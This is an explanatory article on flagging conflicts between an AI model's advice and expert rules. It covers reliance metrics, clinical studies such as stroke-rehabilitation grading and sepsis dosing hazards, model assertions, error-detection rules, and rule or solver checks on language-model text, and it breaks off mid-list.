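# Checking an AI model's advice against expert rules and flagging conflicts for the user

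## What is a rule-based check on an AI's advice?

A rule-based check on an AI's advice alerts people when a model's output conflicts with what experts in the field already know. The model gives advice on a case, and a separate program applies expert rules to the same case. If the results differ, the person making the decision sees a notice of the conflict. The check doesn't change the advice, and the person can still accept or reject it.

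Suppose a patient in stroke rehabilitation lifts a cup to the mouth while a depth camera tracks the joints, and a therapist has to grade how completely the arm moves. A neural network trained on earlier patients rates the movement as normal. But one rule classifies the movement as impaired if the wrist stops too far from the head, as this patient's does. The therapist sees both results beside the video and decides the grade. This example is invented, but it follows the design of a system that Lee and Teo describe in *RuleEdit* and tested with therapists, other health workers and students.

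### The parts and the terms

The arrangement has four parts: a model, a set of rules, a comparison between the two, and a user who makes the final decision.

*Advice* is the model's output on one case as the user sees it, such as a label, a score, a recommendation or a passage of text. An *expert rule* is an explicit condition on what that output should or should not be, taken from or approved by people who know the field. *A Review of Computational Approaches for Evaluation of Rehabilitation Exercises* (2020) gives the example of knee and ankle angles in a squat, and notes that every new exercise needs its own set of rules. The word "expert" sometimes applies only loosely. Lee and Teo's software learned its cut-off values from movements that therapists had graded, so the therapists shaped the rules without writing them.

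The *rule verdict* is the conclusion about a case that follows from one rule or several combined. A *mismatch* is a disagreement between the rule verdict and the AI's advice on the same case. A *flag* is the notice of a mismatch shown to the user. Distinguishing mismatches from flags is useful because a designer may decide to hide some mismatches, such as those based on a weak rule.

A mismatch does not show whether the model or the rule is right. If a case has only two possible answers, exactly one of the two results is wrong, but with three possible grades, as in Lee and Teo's task, both can be wrong. Agreement also proves little, because a patient who leans forward and brings the head down to the cup may pass the wrist rule while hardly lifting the arm.

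A rule-based check can flag correct advice, which is a *false flag*, or fail to flag wrong advice, which is a *missed error*. The usual measures are *precision*, the share of flagged advice that is wrong, and *recall*, the share of wrong advice that is flagged. Suppose a model gives 100 pieces of advice and 20 are wrong. The rules flag 25 pieces, of which 15 are wrong, so there are 10 false flags and 5 missed errors. Precision is 15 out of 25, or 60%, and recall is 15 out of 20, or 75%.

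What the user then does with the advice is a separate matter, and it has four possible outcomes.

| | User accepts the advice | User rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is correct | Appropriate acceptance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

*Over-reliance* means accepting wrong advice, and *under-reliance* means rejecting correct advice. Lee and Teo express both as rates. If *y* is the correct answer, *a* is the advice and *h* is the user's final decision, the over-reliance rate is Pr(*h* = *a* | *a* ≠ *y*), the share of wrong advice that the user accepts. The under-reliance rate is Pr(*h* ≠ *a* | *a* = *y*), the share of correct advice that the user rejects.

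Someone who accepts everything scores 100% on the first rate and zero on the second, and someone who rejects everything scores the reverse, so a study of flags has to report both. If it reported only over-reliance, a flag that made people more suspicious of the model in general would look like a success even though it increased under-reliance. When there are more than two possible answers, someone who rejects wrong advice can still choose a wrong answer. For example, a therapist choosing among three grades can reject a wrong "normal" and then pick the wrong one of the other two.

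### Why users need help

*Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions*, by Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues, comes close to testing whether trained professionals catch a model's mistakes unaided when the evidence is in front of them. In the study, 68 novice physicians and 12 experienced radiologists used CT scans to decide whether patients had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a common and serious lung disease. Each participant diagnosed one case alone, one with correct AI advice and one with incorrect advice. The researchers wrote the advice themselves and told participants that the AI was 90% accurate. Each scan came with a table of lung measurements, and both the scan and the table always pointed to the right diagnosis. The study used no rules or flags, so it bears on whether a check is needed but doesn't test whether one would work.

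In the main experiment, with 47 of the novices, 77% reached the right diagnosis without advice, 90% with correct advice, and 55% with incorrect advice. The rise was only marginally significant, the evidence for the fall is stronger, and each percentage rests on fewer than fifty decisions. Half of the advice was wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate. Jussupow and colleagues calculate that if the advice had been right 90% of the time, overall accuracy would have been about 87%, still well above the 77% without advice. Such advice would therefore improve accuracy on average, but it would still lead some physicians into mistakes they would not otherwise have made.

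The participants thought aloud as they worked, so the researchers could follow how those mistakes came about. Of the 44 novices who noticed the incorrect advice, 36 had initially formed the right diagnosis. Only 24 gave it as their final answer, so at least 12 had abandoned a correct diagnosis.

Jussupow and colleagues sort what they heard into five patterns. In the first, confirmation, the AI's advice agreed with the physician's own view, and the physician kept that view after a brief look at the data. Some physicians had taken their view from the AI to begin with, so they had nothing independent to compare the advice with.

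The other four patterns involve disagreement with the AI. Some physicians followed whichever side they trusted more, without returning to the data. One had read the signs of COPD correctly but followed the tool because she did not consider herself an expert in the disease. Others rechecked only the data behind their own first impression. Others looked only for reasons why the AI had reached its answer. One of them had seen clear signs of COPD but chose emphysema instead because it fit better with the AI's "no COPD". Another rejected incorrect advice by blaming a single lung-density value that was in fact sound. She got the right diagnosis, but the same habit would have led her to dismiss correct advice too.

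Only the fifth pattern, which the researchers call active consideration, worked for both correct and incorrect advice. These physicians reviewed their own reasoning and the AI's answer, and tested both against the data. They were no more confident than the physicians who had explained the advice away with an imagined fault, so a physician's confidence is a poor guide to how well they checked the advice.

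The radiologists ignored contradictory advice more often than the novices did, including when it was correct, and the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. However, the study had only 12 radiologists, so it could easily have missed a real difference. The order of information also mattered. In a second experiment, 21 novices saw the advice only after the scan and the measurements, and many more of them ignored it.

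The table of lung measurements pointed to the correct answer in every one of these cases, so a sound rule applied to it would always have contradicted the incorrect advice. Real patients' measurements are less consistent. It is also unclear whether a flag would have led the physicians to recheck the data or just given them one more opinion to trust or distrust.

### What a flag adds to confidence scores and explanations

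Many systems already give users some help in judging advice. Lee and Teo's screen, for example, shows the network's confidence and the three measurements that contributed most to its output. Both are limited as checks because they come from the network being checked. A network that has learned something false about a certain kind of patient can be confident and wrong, and software will list the top three measurements whether the grade is right or wrong. In the research that Lee and Teo review, some studies found that explanations improved decisions, and others found that they led people to trust incorrect outputs more.

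A flag adds a judgement from outside the network and can point to something specific. The therapist can replay the video and check how close the wrist came to the head. A confidence score of 70% doesn't show the therapist what to check, but it gives at least a rough idea of how likely an error is, whereas a plain flag only marks the conflict.

The rules may also be less independent of the model than they look. In RuleEdit, the rules and the network both use the same camera's record of the patient's joints. If the camera loses track of the wrist, both can go wrong together and no flag will appear.

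### Other uses of the same rules

Developers can put the wrist rule to work in three other ways, and findings about one do not carry over automatically to the rest.

Developers can build an expert rule into a network's training, for instance by penalising the network whenever its output breaks the rule. If that succeeds, the network breaks the rule less often, but the user still receives a single answer with no sign of any remaining conflict.

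A system can also let the rules change the answer automatically instead of flagging the conflict. Lee and Teo's software can do this by majority vote or by averaging the probabilities from the network and the rules, with equal weights by default. Suppose the network puts the chance that a movement is normal at 0.9, and three rules put it at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The average is 0.45, so with two possible grades the answer becomes "impaired". If the system shows only that result, the therapist doesn't see that the network gave "normal" a probability of 0.9. Automatic override saves the user the time and effort of deciding and works well as long as the rules are right, but a flag gives the user a chance to notice when a rule is wrong.

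The third use is explanation. *An exploratory study on techniques for quantitative assessment of stroke rehabilitation exercises* combines a rule-based model with a learned one so that the system can give reasons for its assessments. A check instead uses rules to supply reasons to doubt an assessment. A rule that matched the learned model on every case might explain its assessments well but would never produce a flag.

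### From expert systems to critiquing programs

The idea of writing down expert knowledge as rules is much older than neural networks of this kind. In the 1970s, researchers built medical expert systems, programs that reasoned from stored expert knowledge to a recommendation. MYCIN, which gave advice on infections, used chains of if-then rules. *INTERNIST-I, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, by Miller, Pople and Myers, recounts how a computer scientist and a prominent clinician at the University of Pittsburgh tried to capture the clinician's diagnostic skill across all of internal medicine. *An Expert System for Oncology Protocol Management*, by Shortliffe, Scott and colleagues, presents ONCOCIN, a cancer-treatment program named partly after MYCIN and built around a rule-based consultant.

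In these programs the rules produced the advice. Critiquing programs instead started with the physician's own plan. *Medical Plan-Analysis* (Miller, 1983; a different Miller from the INTERNIST author) described ATTENDING, which took an anaesthetist's plan for a patient and discussed its risks and trade-offs. Miller objected that earlier systems in effect tried to tell physicians how to practise medicine.

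DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, later defined a critiquing system as software that takes in a problem and the user's own full or partial solution, and returns a critique. It also noted that such programs have the practical advantage of working with limited knowledge. The wrist rule, for example, is enough to cast doubt on someone else's assessment of a stroke patient, even though nobody could assess the patient with that rule alone.

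Later programs applied the approach to more routine work. *How to translate therapeutic recommendations in clinical practice guidelines into rules* describes ASTI 3, which compares prescriptions with five guidelines on cardiovascular risk and generates text explaining why a treatment is not recommended. Some evidence suggests that critiques help. In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) found that medical technologists given a critiquing program for identifying antibodies in blood made significantly fewer misdiagnoses across four cases than a group given no decision support.

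A rule-based check on AI advice critiques a plan made by a model instead of a person. This makes the user's task harder in one respect. Physicians who read a critique of their own plan can weigh the objection against their reasons for choosing it, but a therapist who sees a flag on a network's grade has to choose between two results that someone or something else produced. RuleEdit partly addresses this by asking users for their own grade before they see the network's.

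## Where do the rules come from, and how do they produce a flag?

A program can compare a model's advice with expert knowledge only after someone has turned that knowledge into conditions a computer can test. Developers can do this in three main ways. An expert can write the whole rule, including any cut-off values. An expert can choose what to measure and leave software to learn the cut-offs from past cases. Or an expert can list circumstances that might cause errors, and an algorithm then learns which of them tend to accompany wrong predictions.

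Some rules produce their own answer, such as a grade, which the user can weigh against the model's. Others only mark the model's answer as doubtful.

### Rules that experts write in full

Programmers often add assertions to their code. An assertion is a statement that should always be true while the program runs, such as "the patient's age is not negative". If the statement is false, the program reports an error. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to machine learning. A *model assertion* is a function that takes the inputs and outputs of one or more models and returns a severity score, a number that indicates how serious a suspected error is. A developer who wants a yes or no can write a function that returns only 1 or 0.

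By convention, a score of 0 means that the assertion abstains. It doesn't mean that the output is correct, because each assertion covers only one kind of error. The scores don't have to correspond to probabilities, because the methods that Kang and colleagues built on them use only their order. For example, an error need not be twice as likely at a score of 4 as at a score of 2.

One example comes from self-driving cars. A car has a camera and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Each sensor has its own model, which draws boxes around the objects in that sensor's data. The assertion's score is the number of lidar boxes that overlap with no camera box. If the lidar model finds five vehicles and the camera model finds only three of them, the score is 2. At least one of the models must then be wrong, but the score doesn't show which. A vehicle that only the camera model finds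 adds nothing to the score.

Kang and colleagues turned a medical guideline into a rule for checking neural networks that detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. These networks analyze electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Researchers in the field told the team that the networks' output can flip rapidly between classes. European Society of Cardiology guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal to call a rhythm atrial fibrillation. After consulting medical researchers, the team wrote an assertion that the classification should not change from one class to another and back within 30 seconds.

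To apply it, the software records the network's recent classifications and looks for two changes within 30 seconds of each other. If the output goes from "normal" to "atrial fibrillation" and returns to "normal" ten seconds later, the assertion returns 1. If the output stays at "atrial fibrillation" for 40 seconds before returning to "normal", the assertion returns 0. A single change also gives 0, because a patient's rhythm can really change.

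This rule doesn't require knowing the patient's true rhythm, so it can be used on new patients. But it tests only whether the outputs are consistent with one another, so a network that labels a normal rhythm "atrial fibrillation" for ten minutes without a break passes. The rule also limits how fast the output may change, while the guideline sets how much signal a diagnosis needs. A real but very short episode could therefore trigger the rule even though the network was right.

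Such rules take little code. The heart-rhythm assertion needed 23 lines, or 50 with the helper functions it shares with other assertions, and none of the six assertions that Kang and colleagues counted needed more than 60. For common cases, their software library can generate the check from a short description. The developer states what identifies an output, which of its attributes should stay the same, and how many seconds must pass before the output may disappear or reappear. In television footage, the identifier might be a newsreader's name and the attribute their hair colour. If one frame gives a different hair colour from the rest, the library reports the inconsistency and proposes the most common colour as the correction.

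These reports go mostly to developers. Kang and colleagues used assertions to log errors, to choose which data people should label next, and to create training labels automatically. They also suggest that an assertion could trigger an action, such as shutting down an autopilot. A heart-rhythm assertion counts as a flag here only if the software shows its result to the doctor reading the ECG.

### Four hazards for a sepsis treatment model

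Experts can also write rules about the content of a single recommendation. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) did this in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* for the AI Clinician, a model that learned from intensive-care records to recommend treatment for sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure. It recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure.

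Doctors don't agree on the best doses in sepsis, so Festor and colleagues looked for doses that most doctors would consider dangerous. They used expert opinion and published research to define four hazards, which are too much or too little of each of two treatments. Clinicians then refined the definitions over several rounds. Each rule combines a patient's condition with a dose.

| Hazard | Patient's condition | Hazardous dose | How often clinicians gave it |
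|---|---|---|---|
| A. Untreated low blood pressure | Mean arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor, and at most 20 mL of fluid per hour | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| B. Vasopressor overdose | Mean arterial pressure above 95 | More than 0.65 µg of vasopressor per kg per minute, the maximum dose | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| C. Missing fluids | Mean arterial pressure of 55 or less, and central venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluids | 356 of 661 (54%) |
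| D. Fluid overload | Mean arterial pressure of 75 or more, central venous pressure of 15 or more, and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | More than 240 mL of fluid per hour, the maximum dose | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

The pressures are in millimetres of mercury. Mean arterial pressure is the average blood pressure over a heartbeat. Central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, gives a rough idea of whether a patient has enough fluid. Festor and colleagues call it a poor measure but the best one in their data.

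The test used 984,269 decision points from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. For each hazard, the researchers selected the points where the patient met the condition. They then checked whether the clinician had given the hazardous dose and whether the model would have recommended it. Doctors have no agreed cut-off for low or high blood pressure, so the researchers repeated the comparison over a range of cut-offs.

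The model chose the hazardous dose less often than the clinicians for hazards A, B and D. For hazard C, which had by far the fewest cases, the difference was not statistically significant. Across all four hazards, clinicians made a hazardous decision at 21,489 decision points (2.2%) and the model at 20,079 (2.0%). These counts come from the model's training data. The statistical test also treats decision points as independent, although one patient can contribute many, so the p-values are probably too low.

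The clinicians had high rates for hazards A and C, but a match with a rule does not prove that a clinician made a mistake. Patients whose low blood pressure went untreated tended to be less ill in other respects, so some doctors may have chosen not to treat it. The records probably also include some dying patients whose doctors had stopped active treatment.

Festor and colleagues used the hazards to retrain the model. The original version received a reward if the patient was alive after 90 days and a penalty if not. The new version also received a penalty of 30 for every hazardous decision, an amount the researchers chose by trial and error. It made hazardous recommendations at 18,929 points, 12% fewer than the clinicians. Retraining therefore reduced these recommendations but left most of them in place, so a separate check would still have had many to flag.

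No doctor saw a flag in this study, but the same rules could produce one at the bedside. Suppose a patient has a mean arterial pressure of 50, and the model recommends no vasopressor and 10 mL of fluid per hour. This matches hazard A, so the screen could show a message such as "low blood pressure, almost no treatment". The doctor would know which dose to question but would still have to work out the right one.

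The rules also leave most recommendations unchecked. The four patient conditions together cover at most 16% of the decision points, and at the rest, no dose could trigger a flag, however unsuitable. Even for the patient with a pressure of 50, a recommendation of 30 mL of fluid per hour would not trigger a flag under hazard A, because it is above the limit of 20.

### Expert measurements with learned cut-offs

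Hazard A depends on someone specifying the number 55. In many fields, experts know what to look at but have no exact value in mind. A therapist can see that a stroke patient's wrist stops too far from the head without knowing how many centimetres separate one grade from the next. Lee and Teo handled this by choosing the measurements in advance and learning the cut-offs from graded movements.

Their data consisted of 300 videos of 15 stroke survivors and 60 videos of 10 healthy people. Each healthy person performed the drinking movement once correctly and acted out five common faults. The software grades each of two aspects of the movement as 0, 1 or 2. *Range of motion* is how completely the patient reaches the target position. *Compensation* is using other parts of the body to get there, for example by leaning forward or raising the shoulder.

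For range of motion, the software calculates joint angles and the distances between the wrist, elbow, shoulder and head. For compensation, it calculates how far the head, spine and shoulder move from where they started. Each rule uses one of these measurements and has two thresholds, *T*1 and *T*2, which divide the possible values into three ranges, one for each grade.

Lee and Teo tried four ways of setting the thresholds. Two of them start from a typical value of the measurement for each grade, which can be the median or the mean. If *r*0, *r*1 and *r*2 are the typical values for grades 0, 1 and 2, the thresholds lie halfway between neighbouring grades:

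*T*1 = (*r*0 + *r*1) / 2

*T*2 = (*r*1 + *r*2) / 2

As an invented example, suppose grade 2 is the best and the typical distance between wrist and head at the end of the movement is 36 cm for grade 0, 20 cm for grade 1 and 8 cm for grade 2. Then *T*1 is 28 cm and *T*2 is 14 cm. This rule gives grade 1 to a patient whose wrist stops 18 cm from the head. If the network gave the movement grade 2, there is a mismatch.

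A third method sets the thresholds at the 33rd and 67th percentiles, so about a third of the movements fall into each range regardless of how many patients the therapists placed in each grade.

The fourth method, which the finished system used, fits a small decision tree. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, here at most two. For the wrist, the first question might be whether the distance is above 25 cm and, if it isn't, the second might be whether it is above 12 cm. The software uses these cut points as the thresholds. The halfway method uses only the typical value for each grade, whereas a tree uses every graded movement and can shift a threshold if one grade's values spread more widely than another's.

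To choose among the rules, Lee and Teo ranked them by how well they graded patients whose data had not been used to set the thresholds. They then compared sets ranging from the best three rules to the best ten. With the tree method, the overall score rose from 0.816 with ten rules to 0.913 with three, the smallest set they tried. The choice of method mattered less than the number of rules. Thresholds based on medians scored 0.910 with three rules, doing better than the tree method on range of motion but worse on compensation.

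These scores seem higher than the network's own F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and were about 83% for range of motion and 81% for compensation. But the measure isn't named in the table of rule scores, so the two sets of figures may not be comparable. Picking the best rules by their results on held-out patients also makes those results look better than they would be for new patients. If three simple rules did grade movements better than the network, a clinic might reasonably use the rules instead.

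Each rule gives a probability for every grade as well as a single verdict, so a wrist just past a threshold counts for less than one far beyond it. The finished system averages these probabilities with the network's. In this invented case, the network strongly favours grade 2:

| | Grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Rule 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Rule 2 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
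| Rule 3 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.10 | 0.475 | 0.425 |

The average favours grade 1, so the combined answer differs from the network's. But that average includes the network's own answer, which can outweigh the rules when the network is very confident. If the network gave grade 2 a probability of 0.98 and grade 1 a probability of 0.02, the average would be 0.495 for grade 2 and 0.43 for grade 1. The combined answer would agree with the network even though two of the three rules favoured grade 1 and the third favoured neither grade. A system that raised a flag only when the combined answer differed from the network's would therefore miss some of the network's most confident errors. The table on Lee and Teo's screen avoids this by comparing the rules' verdicts directly with the network's grade.

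These thresholds were learned from therapists' grades, not written by an expert, and the researchers took the measurements from earlier work on rehabilitation. Learning the thresholds means experts don't have to invent numbers, but it gives the network and the rules another shared source of error besides the camera. The network learns from the same grades, so if the therapists were too lenient with a certain kind of movement, both the network and the rules will be too.

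Experts could still review learned rules before anyone relies on them. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) included such a review when building an intensive care warning system in *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*. They trained a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, on patients' vital signs and extracted 3,198 if-then rules from it. A typical condition is that blood pressure is falling while heart rate is rising, each by at least a set amount. Statistical pruning left 389 rules, which clinicians reviewed and scored. After retraining, 180 remained.

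The F1 score on test patients from the same hospital rose from 0.48 to 0.52 with pruning and to 0.56 after the review. The researchers also retrained the system at that point, so the last gain can't be credited to the clinicians alone. Wang and colleagues used the rules as the warning system itself and did not test them as a check on another model's advice. Rules extracted from a model would make a poor check on that model because they would reproduce many of its mistakes.

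### Error-detection rules

The rules in RuleEdit grade the movement themselves. A more direct approach is to learn when the model tends to be wrong. Shakarian, Simari and Bastian (2025), in *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI*, review a method that does this with *error-detection rules*. Each rule applies to one class that the model can predict, and has this form:

error in class A ← the model predicts class A AND (condition 1 OR condition 2 OR …)

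If the model predicts class A and at least one of the conditions in that class's rule is true, the prediction is probably wrong. A condition can be any fact about the case, the sensor or the model's other outputs. People design the conditions, and an algorithm learns from past cases which of them belong in each class's rule.

Kricheli, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Error Detection and Constraint Recovery in Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification without Prior Knowledge*, give an example from a model that recognises military vehicles in photographs. The model gives each vehicle a broad label, such as "tank", and a specific one, such as "T-72". One rule reads:

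error in "tank" ← the model predicts "tank" AND the specific label is not T-14, T-62, T-64, T-72, T-80 or T-90

If the model labels a vehicle both "tank" and "BM-30", which is a rocket launcher, the rule marks "tank" as an error. The two labels can't both be right, but the wrong one could be "BM-30" instead. Anyone who knows these vehicles could easily have written this rule. Kricheli and colleagues wanted to see whether an algorithm could recover such rules without help, so they took all their conditions from model outputs.

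The method has been tested less with conditions supplied by experts. Of the three earlier studies of the method that Shakarian and colleagues list, only one, by Xi and colleagues on classifying trajectories, drew conditions from domain knowledge. A therapist treating stroke patients might suspect that the network makes errors when the camera loses sight of the wrist or when the patient leans forward. The algorithm would then count how often each condition accompanied an error among past movements that the network had classified as normal.

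Suppose the network predicts "normal" 100 times and is right 80 times, and that 100 movements in the data are actually normal. The precision of its "normal" predictions is 80%, because 80 of the 100 predictions are correct. Recall is also 80%, because the network found 80 of the 100 normal movements. These figures describe the network's predictions, and the precision and recall of flags are separate measures.

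The camera lost the wrist in 20 of the 100 predictions, and 12 of those 20 were wrong. If the system withdraws all 20, it keeps 80 predictions, of which 72 are right. Precision rises to 90%, but recall falls to 72% because the system also discards 8 correct predictions. Recall can't rise at this step, since withdrawing predictions doesn't find any new normal movements.

Shakarian and colleagues prove a general formula for the gain in precision:

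gain = (share of predictions that meet the condition / share that don't) × (error rate when the condition holds − overall error rate)

For the lost wrist, this is (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.1, which matches the rise from 80% to 90%. A condition therefore improves precision whenever the error rate among the cases it picks out is higher than the overall error rate. This is a weak requirement for a flag, because a condition that picked out 20 predictions with only 5 errors would raise precision to about 81%, even though three out of four of its flags would be false.

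The algorithm therefore needs a limit on how much recall it may give up to gain precision. In the trajectory study, as Shakarian and colleagues describe it, the algorithm looked for the highest precision while limiting the loss of recall. Kricheli and colleagues objected that this goal concerns the quality of the remaining predictions, while the rules are meant to find errors. They changed the goal to the F1 score for detecting errors, which penalizes both false flags and missed errors.

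The two goals can lead to different rules. Suppose that leaning forward picks out another 10 "normal" predictions, of which only 2 are wrong.

| | No rule | Lost wrist | Lost wrist or leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions that the rule picks out | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| Wrong predictions among them | 0 | 12 | 14 |
| Precision of the remaining "normal" predictions | 80% | 90% | 91% |
| Recall of the remaining "normal" predictions | 80% | 72% | 64% |
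| F1 score for detecting errors | n/a | 60% | 56% |

An algorithm designed to maximize precision would add the second condition if a 16-point loss of recall were allowed. If the limit were 10 points, it would stop at the first condition. An algorithm designed to maximize the F1 score would also stop at the first, because the second condition catches 2 more errors but adds 8 false flags.

Kricheli and colleagues build each rule one condition at a time. At every step, the algorithm adds the condition that picks out the fewest extra predictions for each extra error it catches, and discards any condition that would catch no new errors. When no conditions remain, it keeps the best-scoring set of all those it has built. This avoids testing every possible combination, which would soon become impractical because 30 conditions can form more than a billion sets.

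In a system that only flags, the 8 correct predictions in the lost-wrist example stay on the screen with false flags, so whether they are lost depends on the user.

The method also has *correction rules*, which replace the suspect label with a new one. Shakarian and colleagues observe that detecting errors often seems easier than correcting them, and the lost-wrist example shows why. The network was right in 8 of the 20 cases. Suppose the true grade was 1 in 7 of the others and 0 in the remaining 5. "Normal" is then wrong 60% of the time, which justifies a flag, but it is still the most likely of the three grades. Changing all 20 predictions to grade 1 would reduce the number correct from 8 to 7. A person who can look at the video may be able to tell the cases apart when the rule can't.

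### What monitoring teams do now

Few companies seem to have written down much of their expert knowledge as rules. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 people from six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. Most were data scientists and engineers who build or maintain machine-learning systems. The participants described how they notice that a model has gone wrong and find the cause.

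Participants reported writing assertions based on knowledge of their field in only two of the seven sessions, one at a bank and one at an online retailer. The team with the most advanced monitoring did not report writing any. Seven sessions are too few to show how common assertions are across industry, but they show what kinds of rules these teams find worth writing.

Both teams wrote two kinds of assertions. Some test the data that goes into the model, for example that a customer's age is between 0 and 120. Others test how often the model gives a certain answer. One team expected about 5% of its model's predictions to be positive, so a jump to 20% would mean that either the customers or the model had changed.

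Neither kind is an expert rule about a single piece of advice. An age of 140 shows that the advice is based on bad data, but advice based on a plausible age, such as 40, can still be wrong. A jump from 5% to 20% shows that something is wrong with the predictions as a group, but not which customers received a wrong one. The resulting alerts are also meant for the people who maintain the system, and may not help an employee deciding on one customer's loan.

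In five of the sessions, at least some of the knowledge needed to judge the model's output existed only in people's heads. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," one participant told Leest et al., meaning that someone gets in touch when an output looks odd. Some teams wanted to turn this knowledge into more detailed rules for how a model should behave in particular situations, which would come closer to checking individual cases. It was hard to get the knowledge out of colleagues and to decide which situations to write rules for, since no team could cover them all.

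The participants also disagreed about what counts as correct. Data scientists often judged a model by whether its predictions matched the real frequency of an event. By that standard, if 10% of customers fail to repay their loans, a model should predict a rate of about 10%. Business staff judged the same model by whether it met the organisation's needs, such as keeping the number of cases that require action at a certain level.

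These views lead to different rules. Suppose the model accurately predicts that 10% of borrowers will fail to repay, but the bank has only enough staff to contact 4% of borrowers. A data scientist's assertion that the predicted rate should lie between 9% and 11% would return 0, while a manager's assertion that it should stay below 4% would report an error on the same predictions.

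## How can rules check advice that a language model writes as free text?

A language model that advises a doctor writes sentences, so a program has to find the relevant values in the text before it can apply a rule. A rule about drug doses, for example, needs the drug, the dose and the patient's kidney function as separate values. Blood pressures and joint positions don't need this step because they are already numbers, which a program can compare with a rule directly. The program can make mistakes when it extracts values from text, even if every rule is right.

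### From a sentence to a verdict

Suppose a clinic has three rules for metformin, a common diabetes drug that leaves the body through the kidneys. Doctors estimate kidney function with a figure called eGFR, and a lower figure means weaker kidneys. The rules are invented for this example:

- K1: if eGFR is 45 or more, give at most 2,000 mg a day.
- K2: if eGFR is at least 30 but below 45, give at most 1,000 mg a day.
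- K3: if eGFR is below 30, give no metformin.

For example, a patient has an eGFR of 38, and the language model writes, "Kidney function is moderately reduced. Continue metformin, 1,000 mg twice a day with meals." Checking this advice against expert rules takes four steps.

1. **Extract the claims.** A program, usually another language model, lists what the text recommends: metformin, 1,000 mg, twice a day.
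2. **Map them to the rule's variables.** K2 uses a daily dose, so the program multiplies 1,000 mg by two and gets 2,000 mg. It takes the eGFR from the patient's record, because "moderately reduced" isn't a number.
3. **Test them.** An eGFR of 38 means that K2 applies, and 2,000 mg is above its limit of 1,000 mg.
4. **Return a result.** The result is "contradicts rule K2", and the doctor sees a flag.

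If the advice had been 500 mg twice a day, the result would have been "consistent", meaning only that the dose broke none of the three rules. If the advice had been to continue "at the current dose" and the record listed no dose, the result would have been "cannot be decided". The screen should show that result too, because a doctor who sees no result will probably assume that the advice passed.

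The second and third rows of this table show what happens when the extraction goes wrong for the same patient.

| Advice | Daily dose extracted | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Continue metformin, 1,000 mg twice a day" | 2,000 mg | Contradicts K2 | Correct flag |
| "Reduce metformin from 1,000 mg twice a day to 500 mg twice a day" | 2,000 mg (the old dose) | Contradicts K2 | False flag |
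| "Continue metformin, 1,000 mg twice a day" | 1,000 mg ("twice" was lost) | Consistent | Missed error |

The false flag is easier to notice than the missed error. If the flag shows the extracted values, such as "metformin 2,000 mg a day, limit 1,000 mg at eGFR 38", the doctor can see that 2,000 mg was the old dose. The missed error produces no message, so nothing prompts the doctor to look again.

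### A fixed rule engine

The simplest design passes the extracted values to a rule engine, a program that applies explicit rules to stored facts. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) describes thirteen ways to couple a language model with such an engine. In one of them, called Model as Sensor, the language model extracts each value and reports it with a word-for-word quote from the source. Ordinary code then checks whether the quote appears in the source and whether the value appears in the quote. A rule accepts the value as a fact only if the code found the quote and the source is of a kind that can establish such a fact.

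The quote check would catch a dose that the extraction step made up, but it would miss both errors in the table because the extracted doses do appear in the advice. The advice to reduce metformin contains "1,000 mg twice a day", and the advice to continue it contains "1,000 mg". As Handschuh and colleagues acknowledge, a plausible but wrong value can pass every check of this kind, and catching it takes a second reader, a person or some other cross-check. A designer could have two language models extract the dose separately and return "cannot be decided" when they disagree. That would help if one model picked the old dose and the other picked the new one, but not if both made the same mistake.

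The quote check can also reject correct values. This happened when Handschuh and colleagues used a small open model with 8 billion parameters, and accuracy was 45%, compared with 60% for the same model alone. In a dose check, rejected values would lead to more "cannot be decided" results.

The design did well on contracts when it used a more capable model. The test covered 100 agreements spread over 376 documents. A language model working alone failed to produce an exact, complete list for any of the six questions that asked for one. When the model extracted the facts and rules compiled the lists, the system answered all ten test questions correctly. This shows that a model can extract facts accurately enough for rules to use, although the test didn't involve checking advice.

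Their test of telephone triage is closer to medicine and shows how much the results depend on the language model reading answers correctly. Rules chose each question and decided what followed from the answers, while a language model judged whether each answer met a criterion. In 280 runs with 14 simulated callers, this system was right 243 times and a language model alone was right 274 times. All the combined system's errors had a single cause in the judging step, which gave the rules wrong readings of what callers said. The researchers traced the cause through the system's recorded verdicts and corrected that step; the rules needed no correction. The system was then right in 278 of 280 runs, and in 199 of 200 with new callers, about the same as the language model alone.

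A designer can avoid much of the extraction by having the language model enter the drug, dose and frequency in separate fields. Code then writes the sentence from those fields, so the rule tests the same dose the doctor reads. Handschuh and colleagues describe a related pattern in which the model leaves a gap in its text and code inserts the value. But fields work less well for advice with conditions, such as "stop taking it if you are vomiting".

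### Formal logic and a solver

The second design translates the rules into formal logic and passes them to a solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. Let *R* be the rules, *P* the facts about the patient and *C* a claim in the advice. There are four possible results:

- *R* and *P* already conflict, so the solver can't conclude anything about *C*.
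- *R*, *P* and *C* can't all be true, so the claim contradicts the rules.
- *R*, *P* and not-*C* can't all be true, so the claim follows from the rules.
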